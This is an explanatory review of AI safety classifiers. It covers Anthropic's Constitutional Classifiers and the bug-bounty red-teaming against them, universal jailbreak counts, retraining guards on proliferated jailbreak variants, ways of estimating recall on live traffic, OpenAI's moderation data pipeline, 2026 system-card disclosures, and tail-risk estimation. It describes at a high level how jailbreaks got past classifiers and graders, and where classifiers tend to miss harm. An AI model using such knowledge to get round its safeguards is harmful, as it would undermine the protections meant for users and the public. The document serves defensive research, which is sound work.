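Collecting attacks by hand is slow, and a developer who wants to block a new kind of harm has to start again. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic instead generated most of its training data from a set of written rules called a constitution. The constitution lists categories of harmful content, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and of harmless content, such as high-school chemistry.

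The method has four main steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category, then writes harmful and harmless responses to them.
2. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A language model reads descriptions of known attack techniques and generates new attacks.
4. The developer fine-tunes classifiers on all of this data, together with a large pool of ordinary harmless examples.

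The third step is an automated form of adversarial training, although it starts from known techniques rather than from whatever the classifier currently misses. The harmless categories also give the classifier examples close to the boundary, which should reduce false flags.

A developer changes what the classifier blocks by editing the rules, generating new data and retraining. Sharma and colleagues did this when they moved from rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons to a separate set about chemical weapons alone. A policy-reading guard can apply a new rule immediately, but it has to work out what the rule covers each time it checks an item. With a constitution, a larger model can do much of that work once, while writing the training examples, though both methods need someone to think of the rule first.

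The 2025 system had one classifier for prompts and another for outputs. The output classifier scored the answer at every token so that the system could stop it partway. A later drop in the score can't undo a stop, so during training the developers gradually replaced each token's score with the highest score so far. Training on the highest score from the start can be unstable, because only one token in each answer then affects the update.

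### Over 3,000 hours against a prototype

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 183 actively took part. They looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all dangerous questions in a field. Such a method is more worrying than an isolated failure because a person who can't check the science needs reliable answers to many questions. Anthropic gave the participants ten questions about CBRN weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a successful method.

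Sharma and colleagues put the total effort at over 3,000 hours. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies partly on participants' self-reported hours, so it may be too high.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gave, though nine contained answers to more than six. When answers had to match the unguarded model's detail, no report contained more than five, and no participant got more than six across all their reports.

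The result depended heavily on the choice of questions. At the half-detail standard, only four reports answered the hardest question, while more than 30 answered the easiest, so a test with ten questions like the easiest could have produced a much less favourable result. Participants also adapted to the grading. Sharma and colleagues believe many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggested, because the most successful participants had mainly exploited weaknesses in the automated grader.

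To relate these results to real danger, Sharma and colleagues consider a project with several steps and assume a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, based on their most successful participant. If ten steps were independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them would be about 0.6%. But the steps are unlikely to be independent, because a method that works for one question often works for similar ones. This is why universal jailbreaks are a concern.

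A more serious limitation is that the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. Like Redwood's classifier, it was hard to break partly because it blocked so much, so the red-teaming can't show that a usable system would have been as hard to break.

### A usable version and a public test

Sharma and colleagues then built a version that Anthropic could deploy, using smaller classifiers, more harmless categories and different thresholds. It raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. The increase was not statistically significant. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

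These figures come from a classifier whose rules covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the same method to the broader CBRN rules, the false positive rate was about 1.74%. The two headline results, surviving 3,000 hours of attacks and adding only 0.38 percentage points of refusals, come from different systems.

The researchers tested the improved version with automated attacks, and the classifiers cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The tests included techniques absent from the training data, so the classifiers had generalised to some extent. But the attacks all used the same ten questions, and the researchers chose the thresholds to maximise detection on their jailbreak dataset, which may make the result look somewhat too good.

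In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system with classifiers meant to block chemical weapons content. According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it over a week, in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got detailed answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another's method was a borderline case.

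The demo was easier to break than a real service because participants got immediate feedback from an automated grader, while a real attacker might have to carry out the instructions to learn whether they were right. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a real service it could have retrained them and investigated users who kept triggering them. Even so, the 4.4% miss rate on fixed attacks was little help in predicting whether a few hundred people could find a universal jailbreak within days.

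### Successive systems and small counts

Cunningham and colleagues report red-teaming of four Anthropic systems that screen for content related to CBRN weapons. The oldest judged prompts and outputs separately. The second used an exchange classifier, which judges each output in the context of its prompt. The third was a two-stage cascade that sent only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier, and the fourth replaced the cascade's first stage with an activation probe. Attackers in these tests could respond to every refusal, whereas the ablation of the probe used stored exchanges.

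A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets a guarded model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The table adds a 95% interval to each system's rate.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million queries | 95% interval | Production refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 | 0.073% |
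| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 | 0.050% |

The intervals treat each count as a Poisson variable, the usual model for rare, independent events. For the oldest system, the lower end is the rate at which the chance of 13 or more discoveries is 2.5%, and the upper end is the rate at which the chance of 13 or fewer is 2.5%.

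All four intervals overlap widely. The final system's best estimate is less than a third of the oldest system's, but its interval includes rates well above 18.7. If the two systems had the same true rate, there would be about a 15% chance that the final one accounted for at most one of the 14 discoveries.

Pooling the three newer systems gives slightly better evidence. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, or 8.1 per million. If their rate were the same as the oldest system's, a split at least this favourable to them would occur about 4% of the time. Judging outputs in context therefore probably helped, but the counts give almost no evidence about which of the newer systems is best. A developer would need about 2 million queries against each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 18.7 to 8.8 per million at the usual 5% significance level.

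Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because red-teaming queries are not independent. A participant may send thousands of variations on one idea, so one skilled person can add several discoveries or none.

In the campaigns against the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward to $35,000, and gave participants sample questions with their grading criteria. These changes should have made the later attackers more effective, which would understate the improvement. The systems also protected different versions of Claude. To exclude people who weren't really red-teaming, the researchers counted queries only from users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, so a system that refuses less could have more users left out of the count.

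### How long the attacks took

The systems don't rank consistently by discovery time either. Participants found four attacks that got the oldest system to answer all eight questions at the half-detail standard, after a self-reported average of 27 hours. They found one such attack on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. The high-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage cascade took an average of 33 hours to find, although no participant in that campaign got answers to all eight questions that were as detailed as an unguarded model's.

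Attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system during an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. It took 30 hours to find, and nobody got answers to all eight questions at the half-detail standard. This is a good result for a system that, unlike the 2025 prototype, people can use. But the public demo also lasted most of its 3,700 hours before someone broke it, so 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak doesn't make one unlikely in longer use.

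Attackers' skill may matter more than the number of hours they spend. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. A developer who relied only on the bounty results would have missed this. The paper doesn't report a comparable expert effort against the final system, so the final system's lower count may partly reflect who attacked it.

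A successful attack can also make the model's answers less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on the older design and found that one reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49%, and the other reduced it to 32.3%. But the size of the loss varies, and attackers have good reason to look for methods that reduce accuracy less.

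Refusal rates should also be compared between similar systems. The final system's flag rate was 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% of production traffic refused by Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design. They instead contrast it with the 0.38% reported in 2025. The final system refused slightly more than the two systems before it. Its clearest advantage is that it used about a thirtieth as much computation as the oldest system.

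### Retraining after a few observed attacks

If determined attackers will eventually succeed, developers can try to shorten how long each attack works. Suppose attackers need an average of 30 days to find a working method, and the developer needs 3 days to notice it and retrain the classifier. If this cycle repeats, attackers have a working method about 9% of the time. Either doubling the search time to 60 days or halving the response time to 1.5 days reduces this to just under 5%.

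Peng and colleagues tested how much a classifier can learn from a single observed attack. They gave the defender one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model then applied each strategy to different harmful requests, writing 1,000 variations per strategy, a process the researchers call proliferation. They used these variations, along with ordinary harmless prompts, to update the defences of three language models.

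Fine-tuning a guard model, Llama Guard 2, worked best of the five methods Peng and colleagues tried. It cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks using the same six strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 on modified versions of those strategies. They reset the threshold to keep refusals of harmless prompts at about their original level, so the guard wasn't just blocking more of everything. But the harmless prompts used in training and testing both came from WildChat, so the guard may have learned to recognize WildChat prompts, and its false positive rate could be higher on other traffic.

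Oversampling the six observed attacks worked less well than training on new variations of them. When the researchers repeated the six attacks to fill the same amount of training data, the average attack success rate across both kinds of test was 12%, compared with about 1.3% when they used 1,000 variations per strategy. This fits the theory of reweighting, since copies add no new information. Using a more capable model to write the variations helped less, with a success rate about 40% lower for the strongest model than for the weakest.

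A 15-fold reduction on modified attacks is encouraging, but every modification started from a strategy the defender had already seen. Training on five strategies and testing on the sixth would have better measured protection against a new strategy, but Peng and colleagues didn't do this. They also tested on a fixed collection of attacks, so nobody tried to get around the retrained guard. They acknowledge that attackers who know how a developer retrains may be able to exploit the process.

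A guard that isn't retrained can do very badly on unfamiliar attacks. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which proposes a guard that keeps learning after deployment, reports that Llama Guard caught 72% of 100 plainly harmful prompts. For three jailbreak methods absent from its training, Llama Guard caught 50%, 20% and 12% of the altered prompts.

Rapid retraining also requires someone to notice the attack. Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can identify successful attacks afterwards, with checks that are too slow or costly to run while the model answers. This assumption is more plausible for attacks that many people share than for a method that a careful attacker uses once. They also warn that retraining may be inadequate where one harmful output can do great damage, because the developer learns about the attack only after it has worked. Retraining is better suited to misuse that takes many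 exchanges, or to attackers who test their methods on minor requests first.

A more recent system applies the same idea to new kinds of harm as well as new attacks. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter guard model that its developers updated in production over six rounds. Each round begins when they confirm a new threat. The test sets cover three jailbreak techniques and three categories of harm that the guard had not previously addressed. Testing each older version on the threats that prompted later rounds would show whether retraining on known threats also helps with unseen ones.

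## Evidence from classifiers in use

Live traffic is good evidence about false flags and how use changes over time, but weak evidence about recall, because reviewers usually read only the exchanges the classifier flagged.

Suppose a classifier screens 1,000,000 exchanges and flags 500, and reviewers find that 90 of the 500 are harmful. Precision is 18%, and the 410 false flags give a false positive rate of about 0.04%. A test set couldn't have supplied either figure reliably, because both depend on what ordinary users send.

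In *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025) ran an older hate-speech classifier on newer social media posts, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 76%. The old and new posts may have differed in more than age, so changes in language might not explain the whole drop.

Counts of flagged exchanges are harder to interpret. If the number of confirmed harmful cases falls from 90 one month to 60 the next, fewer people may be asking for harmful things, or attackers may have found wording that the classifier misses. A developer can't distinguish between these explanations by reading the flagged exchanges.

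### How little a clean sample proves

To estimate recall, reviewers also have to read exchanges that the classifier let through. Say they read a random 3,000 of the 999,500 unflagged exchanges and find nothing harmful. If a fraction *p* of the unflagged exchanges is harmful, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^3,000. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^3,000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.1%

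That allows for about 1,000 missed cases, so the data guarantee only that

recall ≥ 90 / (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%

The true recall could still be 90%, with just 10 missed cases. A sample of 3,000 unflagged exchanges would then contain none of them about 97% of the time. But if recall were 50%, the sample would still contain no missed cases about 76% of the time, so finding none hardly distinguishes a good classifier from a mediocre one. To be confident that recall is at least 50%, reviewers would have to read about 33,000 unflagged exchanges without finding a harmful one. For 80%, they would have to read about 125,000.

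A language model could grade all 999,500 exchanges instead. If it had a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would mark about 1,000 harmless exchanges as harmful, plus any of the 10 real misses it detected. People could realistically read that many. However, this finds only the harm that the grader detects, and the grader may well miss the same kinds of harm as the classifier.

### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

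Many misses probably score just below the threshold, so it makes sense to read more exchanges there. Reviewers then have to correct for the uneven sampling. If *rᵢ* is the chance that they sampled exchange *i*, the estimate is

missed cases ≈ Σ 1/*rᵢ*, summed over the sampled exchanges that turn out to be harmful

These are called inverse-probability weights. Suppose reviewers read 2,000 of the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged exchanges and 1,000 of the other 989,500. Each harmful exchange they find in the top group counts as 5 cases, and each one they find in the rest counts as about 990. The estimate is correct on average however the missed cases are split between the two groups, but its precision depends heavily on that split. The table assumes 10 missed cases in total.

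| Misses in the top group | Misses elsewhere | Standard error, plain random sample | Standard error, weighted sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 58 | 6 |
| 9 | 1 | 58 | 32 |
| 5 | 5 | 58 | 70 |

When all the misses are near the threshold, the weighted sample is about nine times as precise as a plain random sample for the same amount of reading. A single miss elsewhere removes most of that advantage, and five make the weighted sample less precise than the random one.

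The guaranteed minimum recall has the same problem. If reviewers find two harmful exchanges in the top group and none elsewhere, the estimate is 10 missed cases, or 90% recall. The 95% upper bound for the top group is 29 misses, so recall would be at least 76% if there were none elsewhere. But even if a sample of 1,000 from the rest contains no harmful exchanges, there could still be up to about 2,960 more misses. The guaranteed recall for all traffic is therefore only about 3%, compared with 8% from the plain random sample.

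Weighted sampling therefore works well for borderline misses but badly for confident ones, which are harmful exchanges that the classifier scores very low. New kinds of harm and disguised requests are likely to produce confident misses. Reviewers are more likely to find these if they choose exchanges by something other than the classifier's score, such as user reports, earlier violations by the same account, or a different type of model.

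### Active learning at OpenAI

Finding rare cases matters for training as well as for measurement. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier when only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. The system has certainly changed since, but few developers have published as much about how they label live traffic.

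OpenAI used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose which examples people label next. The developers drew a large random sample of traffic, scored it, and selected texts in three ways:

1. at random, to keep some data representative of the traffic
2. at random from texts that scored above a threshold for some category
3. from the texts whose scores were closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain

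To make the selection more varied, they also weighted each type of source in proportion to the square root of its number of texts, so a type with 100 times as many texts got only 10 times the weight.

Markov and colleagues compared this procedure with purely random selection. Both versions started with 6,000 labelled public examples and added about 2,000 texts from live traffic in each of three rounds. The table gives the share of selected texts in each category.

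| Category | Random selection | Active learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |
| Any undesired category | 3.4% | about 40% | about 12 |

Active learning's gain over random selection is large, though the ratios for the rarest categories are very uncertain. If the table covers all three rounds, random selection found about two hateful threats and active learning found about 40. With so few cases, the true ratio could be from about 5 to 170. After three rounds, active learning had also improved AUPRC more than random selection had in every category.

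OpenAI selected texts for active learning before anyone had labelled them, so the harmful share among texts that look alike should stay the same. Unlike oversampling, active learning therefore shouldn't raise an ideal classifier's scores.

Harmful text that the classifier confidently scores as harmless is still a problem, because two of the three ways of selecting texts depend on the classifier giving harmful text at least a middling score. Only random selection can find harmful text that scores near zero, but hateful threats make up just 0.03% of texts, so even a random sample of 2,000 has less than a 50% chance of containing one. For categories with hardly any examples, the developers had GPT-3 write some.

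OpenAI checked its human labels in a similarly selective way. For each category, auditors reread 10 texts that annotators had labelled undesired and 10 that the classifier gave a probability above 50% of being undesired. This is much more informative than rereading random texts, nearly all of which are harmless. But the auditors would never see a harmful text that both the annotators and the classifier had missed.

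### From public data to live traffic

Markov and colleagues found that classifiers trained on public datasets did poorly on OpenAI's traffic. Those datasets contained mostly short texts from sites such as Twitter and Wikipedia, while users sent much longer prompts that often included worked examples for the model to imitate.

They tried to narrow the gap with domain adversarial training. An extra component, the critic, is trained to distinguish between the classifier's internal features for public text and those for live traffic. The classifier is trained to make these features indistinguishable while still predicting the labels correctly. This requires text from live traffic but no labels for it. They used 100,000 unlabelled texts.

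The next table gives AUPRC on live traffic for ordinary training and domain adversarial training. Models in the first results column were trained on about 90,000 public examples. The second column adds 69,000 synthetic examples, and the third also adds 60,000 labelled examples from live traffic.

| Category | Public | Public and synthetic | With labelled traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 0.417 / 0.491 | 0.551 / 0.476 | 0.843 / 0.818 |
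| Harassment | 0.258 / 0.369 | 0.326 / 0.356 | 0.453 / 0.482 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 / 0.281 | 0.086 / 0.296 | 0.621 / 0.632 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 / 0.453 | 0.093 / 0.507 | 0.443 / 0.533 |

Domain adversarial training helped most when there were no labels from live traffic. Once the developers had 60,000 such labels, it added little in most categories and slightly hurt performance on hateful content. The labels made a much larger difference, raising AUPRC for self-harm from 0.086 to 0.621 with ordinary training. A similar number of synthetic examples had raised it by only 0.023, so the amount of data doesn't explain the gain.

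The synthetic examples did help with hateful content. An earlier version of the classifier had confidently labeled the phrase "black women." as hateful. Many of the synthetic examples came from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", which the developers filled with either a group of people or an object like a "black blanket". These examples trained the classifier not to treat an identity term alone as hateful. Markov and colleagues report that this reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

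OpenAI ran these tests on its own private data, so outsiders can't repeat them. The validation set had about 5,500 texts. If OpenAI drew them at random, only about five would have involved self-harm, so the figures for the rarest categories would be very noisy.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

Developers now publish most of their safety results in system cards, which accompany new models and describe how they were tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, includes several tests of the classifiers that block help with cyberattacks. All the results are self-reported.

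One test measured how often the classifiers blocked requests to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic took real traffic that its activation probes had flagged and had an LLM grade it. The sample excludes any requests the probes missed, so even a very high block rate wouldn't establish high recall on all traffic.

Another test measured false positives. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models and had an LLM identify the sessions that were purely defensive. The new classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, an earlier and more capable model.

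Anthropic also found that the classifiers' overall recall, which it defines as the share of harmful examples flagged across all categories of cyber harm, was nearly as high as Fable 5's. It compiled the examples by category, so their proportions may not match real traffic. Combining the categories could also hide low recall in one of them. Anthropic doesn't mention a breakdown by language, dialect or type of user in its description of these tests.

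*Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5's classifiers would trigger 85% less often than Fable 5's, and a drop in the trigger rate on the FrontierBench benchmark from 42% to 5%. Some of that drop may reflect looser rules rather than fewer mistakes. Opus 5 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's classifiers block, so some requests that were once correctly flagged now count as benign. Users also can't work out from the 85% figure how often to expect a false flag.

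Anthropic became more cautious again with Claude Opus 5.5. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model, published in September, says that the company chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works on reducing false positives. The card's summary of the cyber tests does not report the resulting false positive rate or recall.

The harm from a false flag depends on how the system responds to it. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8. A user who gets a weaker answer loses less than one who gets no answer, so a lower flagging threshold is easier to justify.

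Blocking can be much more disruptive in automated work. seconds0, who published an outside test of Fable 5 on 120 life-science questions, warns that one blocked request can halt an entire job involving several AI agents. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests and its errors were independent, a job of 500 harmless requests would have a 39% chance of at least one false flag.

Classifiers can also change soon after a developer describes them. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to a changelog dated two days later, the previous version had described the initial form of a safeguard on developing advanced LLMs. LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* reports that this safeguard had been invisible to users. Anthropic expected more false positives after making it visible, because a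 visible safeguard is easier to get around, so the classifier has to flag more.

OpenAI's September announcement of GPT-6 Sol and Luna devoted only a few lines to safety, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude Opus 5.5 non attaccherà nessuna azienda*. OpenAI described the two models' restrictions as similar to those on GPT-6 Astra. This comparison of policies doesn't show how often the classifiers are wrong.

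Research papers also don't report how many harmful exchanges classifiers miss in live traffic. The production refusal rates for Constitutional Classifiers cover blocked exchanges but not missed ones, and the published error rates for Google's Gemini probes come from test sets. To support a claim about recall on live traffic, a developer would have to publish how many unflagged exchanges it reviewed, how it chose them and how many were harmful.

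### Estimating rare harmful outputs

Developers can also study rare harmful outputs without waiting for them to appear in traffic. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that an LLM will give a harmful answer to a particular query. This probability helps show how much harm a classifier would have to catch, though it doesn't measure the classifier's recall.

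LLM outputs are partly random, so a model that refuses a request once may comply on a later attempt. Angell and colleagues gave five open models 313 harmful queries, without jailbreaks, and used another model to judge the answers. The table shows the share of queries that got at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One answer, always using the most probable next token | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
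| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With so many answers per query, a judge that wrongly marked just one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful would make about 63% of queries appear to have a harmful answer. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge's actual error rate was lower, at most about one in 50,000 if errors were equally likely on every answer. Judge errors therefore probably don't explain most of the Llama results, although the judge may make more mistakes on some models' answers than on others'.

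Generating 10,000 answers per query is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its activations that pushes it towards harmful answers, then sample from that version and correct for the change:

estimated risk = (1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*xᵢ*) × *p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*)

Here, *k* is the number of answers, *h* is 1 if the judge labels answer *xᵢ* harmful and 0 otherwise, and *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the original and unsafe models give that answer. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe model are harmful, and each is a thousand times less likely under the original model. The estimated risk is then 100 × 0.001 / 500, or 0.02%. Reviewers who instead sampled 500 answers from the original model would find no harmful ones about 90% of the time.

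Like inverse-probability weighting, this method samples where harm is likely and then gives each case less weight. Angell and colleagues also keep the unsafe model close to the original, for example by mixing the two models' predictions or by switching back to the original after the first few words. They choose these settings to reduce the variance of the estimate.

The method's estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate a risk of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. Some reported risks, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹², are far too small for 10,000 ordinary samples to confirm.

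Importance sampling can also miss a kind of harmful answer that the original model sometimes gives but the unsafe version almost never does. A sample of 500 answers from the unsafe version will usually contain none of these, and the estimate will be too low. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so most outside auditors can't use it. Angell and colleagues tested it on single queries to models that don't reason before answering.

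Small changes in wording had large effects on estimated risk. Angell and colleagues had another LLM paraphrase 309 of the queries 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. For one query about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated risk rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful paraphrase. A developer who measures the risk of only one wording could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

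They also used the estimates to predict the worst case among queries they hadn't tested. If a fraction *F* of queries have a risk no greater than some level, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds it is 1 − *F*ⁿ. If one query in 1,000 exceeds the level, that chance is about 95% for 3,000 new queries. Predictions based on 30% of the paraphrased queries matched the remaining 70% well. But the split was random, so most of the "unseen" queries were paraphrases of ones in the first group. The result supports forecasts for more traffic of the same kind, but provides little evidence about new kinds of requests.

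A developer could adapt the method to measure a classifier's recall. The unsafe model would supply plenty of harmful answers, and the developer could use the same weights to estimate what share of the original model's harmful answers the classifier catches. Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates to evaluate safeguards but don't test this. The developer would still have to choose the queries and would need a judge that recognises harm the classifier misses.
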